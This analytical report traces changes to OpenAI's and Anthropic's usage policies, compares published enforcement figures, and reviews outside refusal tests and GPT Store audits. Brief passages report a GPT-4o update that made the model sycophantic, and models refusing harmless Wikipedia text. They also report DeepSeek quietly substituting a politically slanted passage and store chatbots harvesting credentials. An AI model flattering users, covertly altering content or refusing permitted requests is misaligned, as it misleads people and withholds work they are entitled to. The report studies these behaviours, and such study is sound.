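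OpenAI extended its rule on high-stakes uses, although it described the rule as "clarified". The old text required human review before a system automated "high-stakes decisions" in thirteen listed areas, such as housing and migration. The new text covers "actions, decisions, transactions, submissions, and other steps", and the words "such as" now make the listed areas examples. A person now has to review an asylum application that an AI agent files, because filing it is a submission, even though the agent decides nothing about the applicant. OpenAI also limited the rule to steps that "materially affect" someone's rights, safety or similar interests, which may exclude some minor decisions that the old wording covered.

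OpenAI narrowed its statement about reporting harm to children, but the change is easy to miss because it appears among expanded protections for children. In its 2025 policy, the company said it reported "child endangerment" to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. The new wording covers child sexual abuse material and "other child sexual abuse conduct", so it would no longer cover a user who described beating a child. OpenAI may still report such cases, but this sentence is one of the few in the policy that bind the company, and the change was listed under an entry about clarified protections.

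The rules on model training are new to OpenAI's usage policy, which had none in 2025, but the ban probably came from the company's contracts. OpenAI calls the rules existing restrictions, and the new section refers to exceptions in its services agreement. The policy now explicitly bars users from writing training tasks, ranking answers or filtering data for a competing model, even if someone else trains it. It also confirms that research, evaluation and benchmarking remain allowed within those limits.

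By this coding, six changes made the policy stricter, three made it looser and one made it clearer. OpenAI plainly announced two of the six stricter changes and none of the three looser ones. Another coder might split or merge some rows, and ten changes are too few for a reliable rate. But Zhu found a difference in the same direction in safety frameworks.

The revision gave developers of rival models and builders of agents somewhat less freedom, and people who help others with legal or medical questions somewhat more. It also gave approved partners a formal way to get exemptions from the prohibitions. Calling the whole revision "stricter" would be defensible but not very useful. A count of six against three gives these changes equal weight and doesn't show who was affected.

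### Anthropic's weapons and political rules

The weapons clause in Anthropic's June 2024 policy, which is still archived online, was a single bullet. Users could not "produce, modify, design, market, or distribute" weapons, explosives, dangerous materials or anything else meant to harm people. The September 2025 clause, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, had four parts. It named biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and high-yield explosives, and it added bans on developing delivery methods and on evading controls on buying weapons. It also dropped "market, or distribute" and added "illegally acquire". Anthropic's post summarising the revision did not highlight these changes.

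Anthropic's November 2026 text has six bullets on weapons. They cover software for targeting and fire control, the arming of drones, and modifications that make a biological agent more lethal or transmissible. The text prohibits selling or transferring weapons only when doing so is illegal.

Anthropic's political rules, by contrast, became narrower. In June 2024, Anthropic prohibited users from promoting any "political candidate, party, issue or position" and from lobbying officials. A charity that used Claude to write to its council in favour of a cycle lane would have broken both rules. In September 2025, Anthropic replaced the blanket ban with specific bans on deception, lobbying with false information, and targeting voters through their personal profiles. In November 2026, it removed the ban on personal targeting and added a separate section on deceptive campaigns of any kind, including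 rules against concealed sponsorship and networks of fake websites.

Four invented users show how differently the revisions affected people:

| Use of Claude | June 2024 | September 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A licensed gun shop writes an advert | Prohibited | Outside the weapons clause | Outside the weapons clause |
| A company writes targeting software for a weapon | Covered by general wording | Covered by general wording | Prohibited by name |
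| A volunteer writes an honest leaflet for a candidate | Prohibited | Allowed | Allowed |
| A campaign tailors messages to each voter's profile | Prohibited | Prohibited by name | No specific ban, though rules on tracking people may apply |

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI kept the same wording for its ban on "political campaigning, lobbying" and election interference in its October 2025 and November 2026 texts. The volunteer with the leaflet can therefore use Claude, but a literal reading of OpenAI's policy rules out ChatGPT.

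Automated summaries can get such histories wrong. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, which a language model wrote, says the November 2026 policy "now explicitly prohibits weapons development", but Anthropic had prohibited designing and producing weapons since at least June 2024. ConductAtlas has also withdrawn some clauses it had published from this policy, so its quotations are more reliable when they match an archived copy.

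### Hacking, high-risk uses and sanctions

In June 2024, Anthropic's main rules on hacking were two broad bullets under the heading on privacy. They prohibited unauthorised access and violations of the "security, integrity, or availability" of any system. The November 2026 policy has a separate section on hacking, with eight bullets that cover spyware, botnets and denial-of-service attacks, among other things. Most of these clarify the old rule, since a denial-of-service attack already harmed availability. One is stricter, because users may no longer look for flaws in a system without the owner's permission, even if they don't exploit them. Anthropic also stated that authorised security research is allowed, which gives a professional tester with a contract more certainty than the 2024 text did.

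Anthropic also expanded its list of high-risk uses from seven broad areas in the 2024 policy to eleven in the 2026 policy, which names specific acts in each area. Employment, for example, now includes setting a worker's shifts and pay, and housing includes eviction. The list no longer includes automated journalism. Anthropic added the requirements for physical equipment as well.

Some edits changed who can act as the reviewer and who must be told about the use of AI. In 2024, the reviewer had to be "a qualified professional in that field". Now relevant training or experience is enough unless the law requires a licence. A company previously had to disclose its use of AI to its "customers or end users". It must now tell anyone who receives the advice or is the subject of the decision, which clearly includes a rejected job applicant. It does not have to name Anthropic or Claude.

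Anthropic also exempted some favourable decisions from human review, where the law permits. An insurer can let Claude approve and pay a claim in full, but a person has to review Claude's recommendation before the insurer cuts or refuses the payment. The exemption is a loosening under any coding scheme, but it could still improve safety for the people affected if reviewers use the time saved to check refusals.

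Anthropic removed warnings from its list of sanctions and later restored them. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) provided for "a warning requesting a change in your behavior" when the company discovered a violation. The June 2024 text listed only throttling, suspension and termination. Anthropic's summary of that revision, *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now “Usage Policy”)*, covers the new high-risk and disclosure rules but not the removal of warnings. The November 2026 text restored warnings and added that Anthropic may "limit" access. Suspicion is now enough for Anthropic to act, so users face action on weaker evidence, but the mildest listed sanction is milder than in 2024. Anthropic may have sent warnings throughout, even when the policy did not list them.

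### What seems to have prompted the changes

The contract studies suggested that companies revise terms after experience with them, and that adding new rules is easier than deleting old ones. If each bullet in the universal section counts as one prohibition, Anthropic's policy grew from 68 prohibitions in the June 2024 version to 88 in the November 2026 version, an increase of 29%. Much of the increase came from rules on hacking, weapons and deceptive campaigns. Anthropic also deleted some rules. It replaced the bans on multi-level marketing and payday loans with narrower language on pyramid schemes and predatory lending, and a ban on depicting graphic violence with one on promoting, trivialising or glorifying it. Anthropic was much less reluctant to remove language than the lawyers who left faulty clauses in government bonds for decades.

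Usage policies seem to change more often when models gain new abilities than when a company sells the same abilities in a new form. According to *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*, a report on the technology news site Neowin, Anthropic tied its September 2025 revision to its products' growing ability to act as agents. OpenAI's change from "decisions" to "actions", "transactions" and "submissions" and Anthropic's rules for machinery fit the same development. Anthropic's June 2024 revision came at about the time it launched an iPhone app, a plan for teams and access in the EU, but none of the new rules was specific to those launches.

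A policy's wording is better evidence of a law's influence than its timing. OpenAI's October 2025 rule on inferring emotions, including its medical and safety exceptions, closely matches the EU's AI Act, as do its bans on social scoring and on predicting crimes from a person's traits alone. The Act's prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025, four days after OpenAI logged an update to "clarify prohibitions under applicable laws". In 2024, Anthropic prohibited all systems that infer people's emotions. It later added the same medical and safety exceptions, so the law probably loosened Anthropic's rule.

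The link is weaker for professional advice. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, by the American law firm Baker Donelson, notes that both companies' 2025 revisions align with new state laws, such as a California law on AI-generated messages to patients that took effect in January 2025. But in June 2024 Anthropic already required a qualified professional to review medical and legal advice. The California law may have encouraged the companies to keep or restate such rules, but it can't explain why Anthropic already had one.

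The evidence that providers learn from misuse is mostly indirect. Anthropic said its November 2026 changes drew on misuse it had observed, and some of the new clauses are specific enough to make that plausible. One prohibits networks of sites that pose as unaffiliated sources to influence the answers search engines and AI systems give. Another prohibits reselling Claude by routing requests through consumer subscriptions. However, a company could also write such rules after reading about misuse elsewhere.

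By contrast, the companies often loosened rules at times when legitimate customers wanted the prohibited uses. OpenAI removed "military and warfare" while it was planning work with DARPA, and it narrowed the rule on licensed advice ten months after launching a health product, though only the timing connects the second change to customer demand. Anthropic's 2026 policy includes a general statement that its rules don't categorically exclude any industry, which would have been hard to reconcile with the 2024 bans on political advocacy and most police work. These changes suggest that some rules were broader than the companies wanted once customers asked for the prohibited uses, but they don't mean that the companies reduced enforcement.

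Neither company has clarified its rule on spam. Anthropic's wording is the same in June 2024 and November 2026, and OpenAI's is the same in October 2025 and November 2026, so the chair seller still can't tell whether the mailing is allowed.

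## Enforcement figures that providers publish

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months, but did not revise its usage policy during that period. Enforcement can therefore change greatly while the policy's text stays the same. It is harder to tell whether a revision changes enforcement, because providers' published figures cover long periods and rarely show which rule users broke.

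### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes totals every six months for banned accounts, appeals and bans overturned on appeal. The last two columns of the table are calculated from its rounded figures.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Overturns | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturns per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
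| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both grew nearly eightfold, but overturns grew about 25-fold, so the share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. These success rates are approximate because Anthropic may decide in January an appeal filed in December, and it doesn't publish how many appeals are still waiting.

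Anthropic may have made more mistakes in 2026, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. A single faulty classifier could also have caused thousands of wrong bans that Anthropic later reversed together. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), took the same figures as a sign of harshness and called appeals nearly useless because nine in ten fail. It assumed that most people who appeal are developers and other heavy users who depend on Claude for work. Anthropic publishes nothing about who appeals, and if many of them are spammers with plausible stories, a success rate of one in ten could even be too high.

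Social media companies and other online platforms in the EU reverse more of their decisions. Platforms overturned 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested over two years, according to European Commission figures reported by the news service Agence Europe. But those decisions include removals of individual posts, so the comparison is weak evidence about who makes more mistakes.

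Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many of the 11.4 million bans were wrong. If every banned user had appealed and succeeded at the same rate as those who did appeal, Anthropic would have reversed about 1.2 million bans instead of 42,000. The true number of mistakes is probably lower than 1.2 million, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, though some people with a good case don't appeal either.

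### A rise without a revision

Bans have both fallen and risen while a single version of the policy was in force. Anthropic's June 2024 policy was in force throughout the first two periods, and bans fell by 37% from the first to the second. The next version took effect on 15 September 2025, according to ConductAtlas, and stayed in force until November 2026, so it covered the whole half-year in which bans rose to 11.4 million.

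The September 2025 revision could in principle have caused that rise, but not immediately. It applied for the last 108 days of 2025. If Anthropic had started banning accounts at the 2026 rate on the day the revision took effect, it would have banned

11.4 million × 108 / 181 ≈ 6.8 million

accounts by the end of December. Anthropic banned 1.45 million in the entire half-year. A delayed effect is possible, because staff may need months to build a classifier for a new rule. However, that revision mainly concerned AI agents, weapons and politics, and it loosened some of the political rules. It is hard to see how those changes could have led to ten million more bans.

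The rise came before the November 2026 revision, which fits the learning hypothesis from the research on software licences. In August and September 2026, shortly before publishing the new policy, Anthropic also expanded its systems for finding violations and restricting accounts, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). But testing the hypothesis properly would require figures for each rule, and Anthropic publishes only totals.

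### Possible causes of the rise

More users would lead to more bans even if nothing else changed. Anthropic doesn't publish user numbers beside its ban figures, but its revenue gives a rough idea of growth. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) gives quarterly figures that add up to $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. Revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If revenue in the quarter between them was also between those amounts, the second half of 2025 brought in $2.8 billion to $6.1 billion. Revenue therefore grew by a factor of 2.7 to 5.9 from that half to the next, while bans grew by a factor of 7.9. Growth probably explains a large part of the rise in bans but not all of it, although free accounts, which bring in no subscription revenue, may have grown faster than revenue.

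Fake accounts could easily add millions of bans. Anthropic warned investors that some users return through replacement accounts. If one spammer opens 50 accounts in succession and loses them all, Anthropic's total rises by 50. But people rarely appeal the loss of a disposable account, so if such accounts made up nearly all of the increase, appeals should have grown much more slowly than bans. Appeals grew almost as fast, so either many of the additional bans affected people who wanted their accounts back, or the operators of fake accounts have started to appeal in bulk.

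Some bans may not involve misuse. Anthropic's pages for the first two periods described its enforcement as covering only violations of the usage policy. Since the page for the second half of 2025, the description has also included the consumer terms, the commercial terms and the policy on supported regions, so a person could lose an account for living in an unsupported country. The figures from before and after the middle of 2025 are therefore not directly comparable, and some of the increase from 690,000 to 1.45 million bans may come from cases that Anthropic previously left out. The change can't by itself explain the later rise, because the description was the same for both periods. A crackdown on users in unsupported regions could explain it, but Anthropic doesn't report those bans separately.

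Identity checks are another possible source of the bans. According to *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, a user-made Diffchecker comparison of two versions of an Anthropic help page, the company was rolling out identity verification in spring 2026 to prevent abuse, enforce its policies and meet legal obligations. Such checks could expose duplicate accounts or users below the minimum age. The timing fits, but the April version limited the checks to "a few use cases", so they are unlikely to have caused millions of bans.

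Better detection has clearly raised enforcement in one area. Anthropic reported 421 pieces of child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in its first half-year of figures, 613 in the next and 5,005 in the second half of 2025, when it first mentioned classifiers alongside hash-matching. In the first half of 2026 it submitted 15,079 reports, of which 2,018 came from a classifier that finds material missing from the databases of known files. The last figure isn't strictly comparable because the unit changed from pieces of content to reports. Enforcement of one rule can also follow a very different path from the total. Child-safety reports rose eightfold in the second half of 2025 while bans doubled, then threefold in the next half-year while bans rose eightfold.

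The expansion of detection in August and September 2026 came too late to affect the 11.4 million figure, but Anthropic may have made similar changes earlier in the year. If a provider began to ban accounts on weaker evidence, one would expect a steady appeal rate and a higher overturn rate, though more generous reviewers would produce the same figures.

### Why a ban count needs a denominator

A ban count depends on the number of accounts, the share of them that break the rules, and the share of violators the provider catches and bans. Three invented providers with the same number of bans show the problem:

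| Provider | Active accounts | Accounts that break the rules | Violators banned | Bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 million | 2% | 50% | 100,000 |
| B | 50 million | 2% | 10% | 100,000 |
| C | 10 million | 10% | 10% | 100,000 |

Provider A catches five times as large a share of violators as the others, but the last column alone makes all three look equally strict. Dividing its figures by the number of accounts separates A from B, because A bans 1% of its accounts and B bans 0.2%. C still looks as strict as A because it also bans 1%, even though it has five times as much misuse and misses most of it.

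Telling A from C requires an estimate of misuse that doesn't depend on what the provider's systems flag. The provider could get one by having reviewers check a random sample of accounts, including ones no classifier had flagged. This would also give an estimate of the enforcement gap, but reviewers would still miss violations that look like ordinary use, and the checks would intrude on the privacy of people who had done nothing wrong.

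Anthropic has published one enforcement figure as a share of a total. In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, the company estimated that customers who broke its rules accounted for 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion out of $33.2 billion. The estimate covers only customers whose violations Anthropic had identified, and the company expects it to change as monitoring improves.

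This figure is better evidence of commitment than a new prohibition, because cutting off customers who pay that much is expensive, and a company that misleads investors in such a filing risks being sued. But Anthropic had already earned the money when it limited or ended these customers' access. It also has a reason to overstate the risk, since a warning in the filing protects it if revenue is later lower than expected. EconoTimes describes the violations as breaches of usage policies or commercial terms, so some may have harmed Anthropic's business more than the public.

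### What OpenAI publishes

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives figures for child-safety reports and government requests but no total for banned accounts. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports, more than eight times as many as Anthropic. The two companies differ in how many people use their products and how often those people upload or generate images, so the counts don't measure their relative vigilance. OpenAI scans all images and videos uploaded to its consumer services, while Anthropic describes checks on uploads to the products it runs itself.

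Over the same six months, OpenAI received 620 government requests for data other than content, 146 requests for content and 28 emergency requests. These numbers depend on what the authorities want to know, so they do not measure how OpenAI enforces its usage policy. They are also incomplete, because American law lets OpenAI report national security requests only in ranges.

OpenAI's most detailed figures come from its reports under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires online services to publish data on how they moderate content. According to the first report, which covers 17 February to 31 December 2024, all the moderation OpenAI carried out on its own initiative enforced its terms and policies rather than the law directly. This is normal for online services. The European Commission reports that platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce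 their own terms.

OpenAI also described an automated system that tracks each account's violations, sends warnings and can lead to termination after repeated misuse. Human reviewers typically identified the violations that led to a termination. In September 2024, the company released a new version of its moderation model, which it reported had scored 42% better on an internal test. OpenAI used the same technology to moderate GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that users build. Its changelog lists no usage policy revision between January 2024 and January 2025, so the new model changed detection under the existing policy.

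The second report covers the whole of 2025. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* warns that changes to products, policies or measurement methods may affect comparisons between periods. The two reports also cover different services, since the 2025 report added the video generator Sora.

Two of OpenAI's counting rules make it harder to tell how many people it sanctioned. It counts each action separately, even when several concern the same piece of content, and it counts warnings as suspensions of service. If a user shares a fraudulent GPT, and OpenAI sends a warning, removes the GPT and closes the account, the report may list three actions, including a "suspension", even though all three concern one account and OpenAI never suspended the user.

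Counts of user reports need similar care because OpenAI groups them by the category the person chose, even if its reviewers later found a different violation or none. The counts also don't show what happened to each report. In September 2025, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, opened a ChatGPT account posing as a 13-year-old in Dublin and obtained harmful answers about self-harm and eating disorders. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the company left nearly all of their reports of harmful content unanswered. OpenAI promises only to tell people "as appropriate" whether it acted on a report, so it may have reviewed some of these without replying.

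### How far the European template helps

Until recently, companies used different formats and categories in their DSA reports. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common, machine-readable template. Snap's *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026), for example, lists separate sheets for user notices, action against illegal content, action under the company's own terms, appeals and staff. It also lists a sheet labelled "AMAR", apparently for average monthly active recipients, which would supply a denominator for calculating rates.

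OpenAI and Anthropic have published completed templates for 2025, but these are limited as evidence about usage policies. They cover only the EU, and they sort violations by the law's categories, such as the protection of minors, rather than by each company's own rules. A ban for spam might be counted under fraud or "other".

The template was also made for services that host content for other people to see. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), for May to December 2025, includes only the Claude.ai features that fall under the law, and the company found the format "not always suitable" for its service. The reported enforcement includes blocking web addresses in search results, which reveals little about users who ask Claude to write malware. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives average monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search features. That figure is a poor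 denominator for enforcement rates because many people who break the usage policy never use search.

Policy revisions made during a reporting period also make the totals harder to interpret. Anthropic revised its policy in the middle of its reporting period, and OpenAI's revision took effect on 29 October 2025, two months before its period ended, so each total combines enforcement under both versions. Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* describes the template as requiring data by calendar month. If AI providers report every kind of action this way, outsiders could at least compare the months before and after a revision in each category.

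Google, Meta and X also file large DSA reports, but these mainly cover services such as YouTube, Facebook and X itself. Google's report for the first half of 2025 gives figures on government orders for its largest platforms and its search engine. X's figures may include some posts made with Grok, mixed with millions of others. Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to publish anything comparable to Anthropic's regular count of accounts banned under its AI usage rules.

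### Threat reports

Threat reports describe selected cases of misuse that a provider found and stopped. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: hacking, surveillance, influence campaigns, conventional weapons, biological misuse, fraud, and illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs without permission). In each case, Anthropic used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI also publishes threat reports.

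These reports are the best public evidence that enforcement experience influences policy revisions. Hacking, influence campaigns and both kinds of weapons are also the subjects on which Anthropic's policy has grown most since June 2024, and the November 2026 version appeared about a month after the report. This match is far from proof, because any company worried about misuse would think of these subjects, and Anthropic chose which cases to describe.

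Anthropic also cautions that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Readers therefore can't use them to estimate how common any kind of misuse is or how often Anthropic misses it. Routine spam probably wouldn't appear in such a report even if it accounted for most bans.

### Figures that would test a revision

To test whether a revision changed enforcement, outsiders would need monthly counts of enforcement actions under each rule, along with the number of active users. They could then compare enforcement of the revised rule with enforcement of an unchanged one.

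Suppose a provider adds a definition to its rule on spam and leaves its rule on phishing alone. These are invented monthly figures:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users | 100 million | 150 million | +50% |
| Spam bans | 4,000 | 9,000 | +125% |
| Spam bans per million users | 40 | 60 | +50% |
| Phishing bans | 4,000 | 7,500 | +88% |
| Phishing bans per million users | 40 | 50 | +25% |

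Spam bans more than doubled, but much of the increase came from new users. Phishing bans per user also rose, which suggests that enforcement became stricter in general. Relative to phishing, spam enforcement rose by

1.50 / 1.25 − 1 = 20%.

Only that 20% could be an effect of the new definition. It could also have another cause, such as a spam classifier introduced in the same month or a wave of spammers from another service, so the provider would also have to publish the dates of major changes in detection. Monthly figures from before the revision would show whether the rise had already begun, as the learning hypothesis predicts.

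Appeal data could show effects that ban counts don't. If a definition only clarifies the rule, reviewers may make fewer mistakes while the number of spam bans stays the same, and the overturn rate for spam should then fall. Warnings, blocked requests and conversations that Claude ends when users abuse it would need their own columns, because ban counts don't include them.

Providers may fairly object that publishing details about classifier thresholds, and perhaps about very rare offences, would help people evade detection. But a monthly count of spam bans would be of little use to a spammer.

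If Anthropic keeps its present format, its totals for the second half of 2026 will cover both the expanded detection of August and September and the first seven weeks of the new policy. Further growth in users may also increase bans, and the totals won't separate these effects.

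## Outside tests of models and products

Outsiders can test enforcement without waiting for providers to publish better figures. They can send a model the same prompts every few weeks and count the refusals, or search a provider's store for products that its rules prohibit. Researchers have done both, and found that refusals rose and fell while the usage policy stayed the same, and that prohibited products were still available. Nobody appears to have timed such a test around a policy revision, though the same methods would work.

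### AI Watchman's repeated tests

The AI Watchman system gives several models the same test every two weeks and posts the results online. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) describe how they built it and what it recorded in the summer of 2025.

Dai and colleagues began with 401 social issues studied by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and added 20 that censors often remove from the Chinese web. They collected about ten English Wikipedia pages for each of the 421 issues. Because some pages covered several issues, this left 3,121 different texts. They fixed the version of each page so that later edits couldn't affect the results, and used software to translate the texts into Chinese for DeepSeek's model.

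Each prompt is a request for the model to repeat one page word for word. An explicit refusal counts whether it comes as a sentence or an error code. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate tool that flags text in categories such as violence and self-harm, runs every week on the page without the request.

| System | Average share of texts refused or flagged | Texts with different results in different rounds |
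|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 173 |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 62 |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 2.4% | 92 |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 7 |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 3 |

The results differ widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. DeepSeek refused about 31% of the texts on sensitive Chinese topics, while GPT-5 refused 0.4% of them. Violence accounted for 81.5% of the moderation endpoint's flags. One of the flagged texts was a biographical passage about the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter.

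Dai and colleagues chose Wikipedia because its articles are neutral in tone and rarely contain anything a provider prohibits. The test therefore mostly measures refusals of harmless requests. A lower refusal rate could equally mean looser enforcement or fewer mistaken refusals.

OpenAI had announced that GPT-5 would refuse outright less often than earlier models, and AI Watchman confirmed it. But the two models differed mainly in one kind of refusal. GPT-4.1 often gave the length of the text as its reason, and such cases made up 69.8% of its refusals, compared with 5.2% of GPT-5's. If those shares hold for the average rates, the refusals for other reasons come to

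3.9% × (1 − 0.698) ≈ 1.2%

for GPT-4.1 and

1.2% × (1 − 0.052) ≈ 1.1%

for GPT-5, which is almost no difference. The stated reason may not be the real one, though. GPT-4.1 refused the page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China because of its length, while also calling it sensitive, yet in more than 380 cases it repeated a longer article.

AI Watchman also recorded changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. GPT-5's refusal rate for pages on abortion rose from zero to 20% in the first week of September, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% about a week later. The reasons listed in GPT-5's refusals included "detailed medical instructions or dosages". On 3 September, Texas legislators passed a bill that lets private individuals sue distributors of abortion medication. Dai and colleagues raise the possibility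 that the bill and the abortion refusals are connected, but stress that they can only speculate.

OpenAI's changelog has no entry between January and October 2025, so the same usage policy was in force throughout. Anyone who followed only the policy's text would have missed all of these changes.

### Why refusals can change under the same policy

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so part of any change is chance. To check the rise in refusals on abortion, Dai and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 several pages another 100 times each. It explicitly refused to repeat the page "Abortion" 88 times and avoided repeating it in other ways the other 12 times. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused a control page about skilled workers. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although the regular rounds had never recorded a refusal of that page.

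A single run per page can therefore mislead. Dai and colleagues concluded that refusals on abortion probably did increase, which seems right, since a page with an 88% chance of refusal would rarely avoid one by chance. However, they ran the 100 repetitions only after the rise, so there is no equally precise figure from before it.

The percentages also come from only about ten pages per topic, so the rise from 20% to 60% on Israel amounts to roughly four more refusals. AI Watchman follows 52 categories for each system, so some will jump by chance in any given month, and researchers look most closely at the biggest jumps.

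A company-wide policy change should also appear in more than one product. The rise on Israel appeared in GPT-4.1 but not in GPT-5 or the moderation endpoint, which is evidence against a company-wide change, although OpenAI may have been testing a change on one model. The rise on abortion appeared in both GPT models within about a week, so a common cause is more plausible there.

Updates to a model can change its behaviour by accident. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o more sycophantic, or too eager to please. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *SpecEval* that this contradicted OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. OpenAI blamed the way it had weighted feedback signals. A similar mistake could make a model refuse more or fewer requests without anyone at the company intending it.

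The measurement method can also change. AI Watchman detects refusals partly by stock phrases, and Dai and colleagues had to write an almost entirely new list for GPT-5. On 15 August, eight days after GPT-5's release, they also began resending texts that a model had refused as too long, after cutting them to 19,000 characters. This correction makes sense, but it can lower the measured refusal rate in the same month that a new model arrives.

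Models can also withhold text without refusing. GPT-5 sometimes offered a summary or a version with the graphic parts removed. DeepSeek replaced a passage about Taiwan with one that called the island an "inalienable part of China". AI Watchman doesn't count such answers in its refusal rates, and OpenAI has moved its models toward partial answers of this kind. A fall in refusals may therefore mean that users get more of what they asked for, or only that models withhold it less openly.

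Even a large and consistent pattern in test results doesn't establish its cause. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) tested models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI with requests for flyers and poems that criticised governments. The Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, found the models significantly less likely to criticise regimes that restrict free expression. It could not say whether the companies intended this. The same refusals could result from caution a model learned from its training data or from a company's instruction to respect local laws.

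### Audits of OpenAI's store of custom chatbots

Another way to test enforcement is to look for products that openly break the rules. In early 2024, OpenAI opened the GPT Store, where users publish their own versions of ChatGPT. A builder writes instructions for the chatbot and can add files or connections to outside services, but doesn't change the underlying model. OpenAI's rules for builders prohibited, among other things, chatbots made for romantic companionship.

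Su, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *GPT Store Mining and Analysis*, examined 1,000 chatbots from the store and found eight that offered prohibited services. Two were virtual girlfriends, two concerned gambling, and the others included a tool for writing academic papers and one called "Anti-Communist GPT". This 0.8% is not a violation rate for the store, because the researchers were mainly interested in security flaws, picked chatbots that could handle files or run code, and found the eight by hand. They reported no accuracy check for these judgements, some of which are debatable. For instance, OpenAI has banned political campaigning and lobbying, but a chatbot can discuss communism without doing either.

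In a much larger study, *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2025) examined one rule, a ban on collecting certain data. They gathered 119,274 custom chatbots in May 2024, mostly through independent sites that list them, and studied the chatbots' connections to outside services, which OpenAI calls Actions. Each Action comes with a written specification of the data it requests, so they could check for prohibited data without running the chatbots.

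OpenAI prohibited builders from collecting passwords and API keys (codes that give software access to an account). Wu and colleagues found that 9.1% of the chatbots with Actions collected such credentials. One task-management assistant, for example, asked for the user's name and password. But only 4.6% of the chatbots had any Actions, so the share of all chatbots was

9.1% × 4.6% ≈ 0.4%,

or about 500. API keys were much more common than passwords, which only 0.7% of the chatbots with Actions collected.

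A language model sorted the data descriptions into 145 types. Three people checked 2,013 randomly chosen descriptions and judged about 92% of the labels correct. That is good for so many types, but the overall figure doesn't measure the model's accuracy on passwords. Wu and colleagues also compared each Action with its privacy policy and found that only 5.8% of Actions clearly disclosed everything they collected.

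Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, tested behaviour as well as descriptions. They searched the store for romantic, cybersecurity and academic chatbots, had software write prompts suited to each chatbot and to OpenAI's rules, and had a language model judge the answers. Of 782 chatbots, 58.7% gave at least one answer that broke a rule. The judge agreed closely with human reviewers, with an F1 score of 0.975 out of 1. (F1 falls both when the judge misses real violations and when it reports false ones.)

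The high rate depends partly on how Rodriguez and colleagues defined a violation. A chatbot failed if even one answer broke a rule, because they wanted to know whether it could produce prohibited content, not how often it did. Take an invented chatbot that breaks a rule in 5% of its answers. It has a

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

chance of failing a test with five prompts, and a

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

chance with twenty. A test with more prompts would find more violators in the same store.

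The three studies' headline figures range from 0.4% to 58.7%, but they don't contradict one another because each study tested something different. Su and colleagues looked for chatbots that obviously offered a prohibited service, Wu and colleagues looked for one kind of data collection, and Rodriguez and colleagues pressed chatbots in three risky areas until some of them failed.

Rodriguez and colleagues also tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o without customisation. They found that most of the violations came from the underlying models, and that customisation tended to amplify them without creating new kinds of failure. If OpenAI had removed every offending chatbot from the store, users could still have got many of the same answers from ChatGPT itself. Stricter review of the store would have helped mainly with chatbots whose stated purpose broke the rules, such as the virtual girlfriends.

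It is unclear how much OpenAI reviewed the chatbots. Rodriguez and colleagues describe automated and manual checks before publication, while Wu and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that it may not review chatbots at all. Prohibited chatbots were easy to find, and a search for "girlfriend" brought up many.

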